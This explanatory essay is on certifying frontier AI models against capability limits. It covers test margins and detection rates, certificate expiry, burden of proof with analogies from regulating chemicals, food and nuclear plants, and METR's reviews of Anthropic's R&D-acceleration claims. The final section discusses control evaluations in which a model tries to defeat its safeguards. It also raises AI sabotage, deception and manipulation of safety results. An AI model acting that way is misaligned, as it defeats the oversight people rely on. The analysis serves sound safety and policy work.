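A single model can also score well above the trend. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored within about a point of the line. Anyone tracking only Opus models would have missed the jump.

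In the certificate, a jump of 5.8 points on top of six months of normal progress would use up 12.8 points, more than the 12 reserved for progress and unknown error, and leave nothing for a mistake in the test. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 also exceeded the trend by 5.8 points. If the allowance for unknown error should match past surprises, as the NRC's minimum administrative margin does, 5 points is too small. About 10 points would leave room for one surprise of a known kind and another of similar size, and would lower the acceptance limit to about 145.

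A jump in capability can always exceed a margin based on a trend, because the trend averages over jumps. Requiring a new certificate for every new model helps, because a model that jumps then has to be tested again. This doesn't work if the jump comes from an ability that the old tests can't measure.

### Testing while the models improve

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out mathematically how tests fall behind AI capabilities. They place danger on a single scale and estimate it as the highest level any test has demonstrated. They assume tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there, so the estimate can't exceed the true level.

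A quantity *r* describes how thoroughly the tests cover each part of the scale. If coverage is even, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing of a threshold is

1 − e^(−*rd*),

where *d* is how far the model has moved past the threshold. Where coverage is uneven, *rd* becomes the total coverage between the threshold and the model's true level. With even coverage, the estimate falls short of the true level by 1/*r* on average.

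Suppose *r* is 0.25 per point, which gives the certificate's average shortfall of 4 points. When a model first reaches the limit of 170, there is no chance that the tests show it. The chance reaches 95% only when the model is 12 points past the limit, about ten months later at 14 points a year. To have a 95% chance of a warning in time, an authority would have to raise the alarm at a demonstrated level of 158.

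The certificate allowed only 7.6 points for the same purpose, on the assumption that shortfalls cluster closely around 4. In the model of Bova and colleagues, shortfalls vary much more, with many small ones and a few very large ones. Twenty retests should be enough to tell these two patterns apart, so an authority should look at the individual shortfalls before relying on their average and standard deviation.

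The more worrying case is when tests become sparse at the top of the range, as METR's did when it ran out of long tasks. Suppose coverage is 0.25 per point up to 150 but only 0.05 per point above that. Models below 150 still show an average shortfall of 4 points, so retesting earlier models would not reveal the problem. For a model at 170, the average shortfall is 14 points, and the chance that its tests show at least 158 is 45%, compared with 95% if coverage had stayed at 0.25.

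Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the money for new tests between tests close to the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers. The tests near the frontier track steady progress, and the tests for severe dangers limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. Bova and colleagues also note that competition between developers can prevent testing resources from building up or stop people from acting on the results.

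The work is theoretical, and the numbers above come only from applying its formula. Real tests measure many abilities, and evaluators would struggle to estimate *r*, as the paper acknowledges. Testers could try to estimate it by planting skills of different strengths and checking what share of them the tests reveal at each level. They could then stop issuing certificates for levels where the share is low.

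### When a certificate should lapse

An authority can turn the margin into an expiry date. In the example, subtracting the allowances for bias, uncertainty in the bias, and unknown error from the capability limit leaves 157.4. The gap between the model's score and 157.4 is the room left for progress. Dividing that gap by the yearly rate of progress gives the number of years until the certificate should lapse.

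| Score | Valid for, at 14 points a year | Valid for, at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 150.4 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 145 | 11 months | 5 months |
| 140 | 15 months | 7 months |

This is fairer than a single acceptance limit with a fixed term, since a model far below the limit needs fewer retests. It also shows when certification becomes impractical. METR's full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so if a certificate lasted a month, the next test would take up a large part of that time.

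A date alone is not enough, because a developer can change a model the day after it passes. Under the EU code, developers must state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their justification, and update their report if one occurs. Samwald and colleagues' list of what can require an update includes further training, access to new tools, more computing time when the model is used, serious incidents and better test methods. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

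These triggers are well chosen, but the code applies them only when a change is "material", which the developer judges first. A certificate could use a more definite rule, under which any change to the weights would suspend it, just as a new version of a criticality code requires a new validation. To avoid a full test after every small update, the developer could run a short automated test and keep the certificate if the score had risen by less than an agreed amount since the last full test. Using the last full test as the baseline would prevent many small gains from adding up unnoticed. The certificate would also name the tools and the largest computing budget it covers, and would lapse if the developer offered more.

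Some capability gains come from outside the developer. If researchers publish a technique that raises the scores of similar models by 6 points, every certificate based on the older technique loses 6 points of margin, even though no model has changed. The authority itself would have to watch for such discoveries and shorten the validity periods of the affected certificates.

Retesting on a fixed date catches capability gains that nobody reports. The code requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but exempts models whose capabilities have not changed. That exemption is too generous for a certificate, because the purpose of the retest is to find out whether capabilities have changed.

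Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models up to a date no more than 30 days earlier. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed. For a model used only inside the company, it allows itself 30 days to do this after determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed. Thirty days of ordinary progress uses up only about 1.2 points of the margin. But a model with a sudden jump in capability could do a month of AI research before anyone outside the company had read an analysis of it.

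A certificate's expiry date only works if somebody can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or reduce its computing budget when the certificate lapses. Once a developer has published the weights, people can keep their copies and continue adding tools and training, so a certificate for an open-weight model would have to allow in advance for everything anyone might later do with it. At the example's pace of 14 points a year, five years of gains would require 70 points of margin. Even if fixed weights gained at only a third of that pace, the acceptance limit would be about 134.

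## Deciding who must prove what when the evidence is inconclusive

Even with a clear limit, a sensitive test and a generous margin, a certification result can be inconclusive. The decision then goes against whoever has the burden of proof. In a statistical test, the starting assumption determines who has that burden, and it matters most when the test is weak.

Suppose an authority forbids AI models that succeed in more than 1% of attempts at a certain cyberattack. It could presume that a model is safe and block it only if tests show, at the 5% significance level, that its success rate is above 1%. Or it could presume that the model is dangerous and allow its release only if tests show, at the same level, that the rate is below 1%. The table gives the chance of release under each rule, assuming independent attempts.

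| True success rate | 50 trials, presumed safe | 50 trials, presumed dangerous | 1,000 trials, presumed safe | 1,000 trials, presumed dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | nearly 100% | 0% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% | 0% | 95% | 3% |
| 3% | 81% | 0% | 0.2% | nearly 0% |

With 50 trials and a presumption of safety, a model is blocked only if it succeeds at least three times, so a model whose success rate is three times the limit is usually released. With a presumption of danger, even a model with no successes is blocked, because a model exactly at the limit would also have none 61% of the time. With 1,000 trials, both rules release a model with up to 4 successes and block one with 16 or more, so the presumption matters only for models with 5 to 15 successes.

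Equivalence testing starts from a presumption of danger. To show that two things differ by less than some tolerance, the tester first assumes that they differ by at least that much. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* explains that showing this typically takes two one-sided tests, one for each end of the tolerated range.

For field studies of pesticides and bees, EFSA's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* recommends an equivalence test that assumes the pesticide is harmful, because simpler, earlier checks have failed to exclude the risk. Suppose regulators tolerate a 10% loss in colony size, and a study estimates a loss of 4% with a standard error of 5 percentage points. An ordinary test finds no significant effect. But the 95% upper bound is 4 + 1.645 × 5 = 12.2%, so the pesticide fails the equivalence test. If the applicant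 pays for nearly three times as many colonies, the standard error drops to about 3 points and the upper bound to 8.9%, so the pesticide passes with the same estimated loss.

This gives applicants a reason to run good experiments, which *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* counts as the method's main advantage for genetically modified crops. The tolerance still has to reflect which differences matter, because one that is too tight would block harmless products. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* notes that many differences between a modified plant and an ordinary one are harmless, and warns against letting statistics decide food safety automatically.

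### Why safety is harder to prove than hazard

In 1985 the biostatistician Irwin Bross published a paper titled *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult Than Proof of Hazard*. Much of the difficulty is that proving safety takes a larger sample. Suppose 10% of people get some illness without exposure to a chemical, and exposure doubles that to 20%. A study needs about 270 exposed and 270 unexposed people for a 95% chance of detecting the increase. Suppose instead that the chemical does nothing, and its maker wants the same chance of proving that it adds less than one percentage point to the risk. That takes about 19,500 people in each group, 72 times as many.

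The maker has to prove safety for every kind of harm that matters, whereas one proven harm is enough to show a hazard. A study that was big enough to prove a large hazard but didn't prove one may therefore be far too small to prove safety.

Senn (1993) identified a problem with trials meant to show that a new drug works as well as an established one. Finding a difference would prove that the trial could detect one, but its sponsors hope to find none, and that result does not prove that the trial could have detected a difference. A larger sample does not solve this problem. An AI test in which the model fails every task has the same weakness, so proof that the test can detect a skill must come from another source, such as a test of a model with a planted skill.

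### Who has the burden in law

US nuclear law puts the burden of proof on the operator. Under 10 CFR 70.61(d), licensees must demonstrate that their processes are subcritical, and the NRC expects a stronger justification the smaller the margin they request. These margins take up storage space and reduce output. Operators can usually meet the burden because physicists know what makes a system critical and can check their calculations against experiments. But the proof covers only the plant as the operator described it. At Tokaimura in Japan, the approved process was safe, but workers departed from it and caused a criticality accident.

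US law has presumed new food additives unsafe since 1958, and a company has to show a reasonable certainty of no harm before it can sell one. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a paper about the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), compares food regulation with medicine, where a company has to disprove the assumption that its drug has no effect. A food company has to disprove the opposite assumption, that its product has an effect, so the burden of proof is on the applicant in both cases.

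The American rule has a large exception for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Companies have been able to decide for themselves whether an ingredient qualifies, and a 2016 FDA rule kept notifying the agency voluntary. In 2025 the US health secretary directed the FDA to look into closing this route. The exception can also let old mistakes persist. Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, stayed in food for decades on this basis, until the FDA ruled in 2015 that they no longer qualified.

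The EU's chemicals law, REACH, which took effect in 2007, extends the duty to industrial chemicals. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data, under the slogan "no data, no market". Producing the data is expensive and involves testing on many laboratory animals. The EU's chemicals agency examines only a sample of the registrations in depth, so a company can keep selling a substance even if its data are poor. For most substances, authorities must still show an unacceptable risk before restricting them.

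The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA had to show that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, and it generally needed some evidence of risk or heavy exposure before it could order tests, so companies had little reason to find out whether their products were harmful. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later.

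Congress changed the law in 2016. EPA now has to reach a finding on a new chemical's risk before a company can sell it, and can order tests more easily. For chemicals already in use, EPA still has to show the risk. In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, EPA issued a ban on the last type of asbestos that companies still imported.

### Anthropic's decisions under uncertainty

AI developers have mostly chosen their own burden of proof. Under the policy Anthropic followed in May 2025, it could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was well short of the danger thresholds, so an unclear result counted against release with those safeguards. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not shown that the model could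 do so either.

Anthropic released the model with its level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic later described the cost as reasonable, so it was practical to presume the model dangerous.

By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

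Anthropic's uncertainty was enough for it to add safeguards, but by its own account that uncertainty was a weak argument for action by the rest of the industry. This would be expected if outsiders, unlike Anthropic, presume that a model is safe until someone shows it is dangerous. The same evidence can then justify precautions inside a company but fail to persuade a government.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) would put the burden of proof on all leading developers. It recommends that they make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and that third parties judge whether the argument is adequate. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

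Anthropic applied a low burden of proof when it decided in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and its expectations of later models, not on the performance of current ones.

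The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold if AI plausibly caused much of it.

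Acting on a forecast makes sense when benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The company's incentives are less of a worry here because the forecast led it to declare a threshold met. An equally private forecast that a threshold was not about to be met would deserve much less trust.

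### What METR could and could not check

METR has had more access to this evidence than any other outsider whose findings are public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

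The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box. Employees could also see from the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level.

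Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, so the follow-up could only lower the result. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026), summarising its original review, said that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. A laboratory makes the same mistake when it records a result below the detection limit as zero.

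METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Under a strict burden of proof, Anthropic's case would have failed even though its conclusion was probably right. But the evidence from public use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model.

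When METR reviewed the next risk report, it could compare the public text with confidential data. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

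METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. It reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate, based on a benchmark index, that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

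The threshold is a factor of 2 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic would fail if it had to prove that it was below the threshold, and so would a regulator that had to prove Anthropic was above it. With the same relative uncertainty, only an estimate below about 1.4 or above about 2.5 would settle the matter regardless of who had the burden of proof.

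Even that interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR staff do not all interpret the policy the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as saying that the threshold looked already crossed, a few days before Anthropic announced it.

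Outsiders can check much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a real concern if the danger is that AI progresses too fast. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion, because another team can't repeat the analysis from the public text.

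Several arrangements affected METR's independence from Anthropic. It took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. In the spring, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review. It did not, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

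In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR now has access similar to an employee's. That is a large improvement on a factory choosing its own laboratory, although Anthropic still chooses which evaluators get access. If the developer has the burden of proof, evidence that it withholds from everyone should count against it. Evidence that an independent evaluator has seen but the public has not is worth something, though the check would depend less on the developer's goodwill if a government body had the legal power to demand the evidence.

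### Too strict or too late

Requiring proof that a model lacks dangerous abilities could forbid every advanced system. If failing to rule out a dangerous ability had meant a ban, Claude Opus 4 could not have been released in 2025, and its stronger successors would probably have been banned too. Some of those models may have been harmless, but nobody would have found out. The evidence from public use that helped clear Opus 4.6 would not exist. A ban by one country or company would also leave other developers free to continue.

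A duty to prove danger has the opposite problem, because the proof may arrive after the harm. If a developer's rate of progress doubles and confirming this takes six months of results, the developer will have made a year's normal progress by then. Some proof is also impossible to get. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could guide an entire biological attack, so testers study parts of the process, and one missing or uncertain part is enough to argue that the model couldn't guide all of it.

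The developer should usually carry the burden of proof, since it has the model, the data and the money for tests. How much it must prove should depend on what happens if it fails. A plausible suspicion seems enough to require safeguards or an outside review, which do relatively little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but a permanent ban on a widely useful system needs stronger evidence. EFSA's bee guidance sensibly starts with a simple check and requires the applicant to disprove harm only if that check can't exclude it. An AI authority could do the same, and keep the model under restrictions while the developer runs a larger study.

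OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each agreed limit. This rightly puts the burden of proof on developers, but only on those that accept they have reached the limit. A developer that claims to be just below it would not have to demonstrate its safeguards, so the rule also needs to assign the burden of proof for that claim.

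Developers that sign the EU code of practice may proceed only if they determine that the serious risks are acceptable, so an inconclusive assessment should stop them. The code also asks for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find qualified evaluators. But the developer has the burden of proof and also decides, at least at first, whether it has met that burden.

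### From "it cannot" to "it is safeguarded"

As AI models improve, developers can rely less on showing that the models are incapable of harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025, described this change early. A test of biological laboratory skills came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year. He was partly right. Anthropic could no longer make that argument for basic biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, but METR still accepted a version of it for automated research a year later.

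The replacement argument is that the developer can stop a capable model from doing harm. In a control evaluation, human testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards. They devise strategies it might use, often with help from AI, and measure whether it can carry them out without the safeguards stopping it.

Safeguards are in one way easier to test than inability, because testers can use a model that certainly has the dangerous skill. This answers part of Senn's objection, since a failed attack can't simply mean that the attacker was incompetent at the task. But the statistics are no easier. If a model would succeed in 20% of harmful attempts without safeguards, and the authority tolerates 0.2%, the safeguards have to stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. To show this with 95% confidence, they have to stop all of 299 such attempts. The attempts also have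 to be independent, and they won't be if a single trick gets past the safeguards every time.

Certifying a model's safeguards also differs from certifying that it lacks a capability. A stolen model still lacks the capability, at least until the thief trains it further, but the thief can run it without the developer's classifiers. Safeguards also depend on people operating them as designed, as the safety of the precipitation tank at Tokaimura did. An authority that sets an absolute capability limit therefore can't accept safeguards in place of evidence that the model is below the limit. To accept them, it would have to rewrite the limit to allow a more capable model as long as specified protections work.

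In its current policy, Anthropic expects the argument that an AI system won't sabotage its developer to change gradually. At first, the argument can rest mostly on what the system is unable to do. As that becomes harder to show, the developer has to add monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the system has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind these assessments and be capable of manipulating the results. The developer would then have to prove that its evidence was sound before using it to show that its model was safe.
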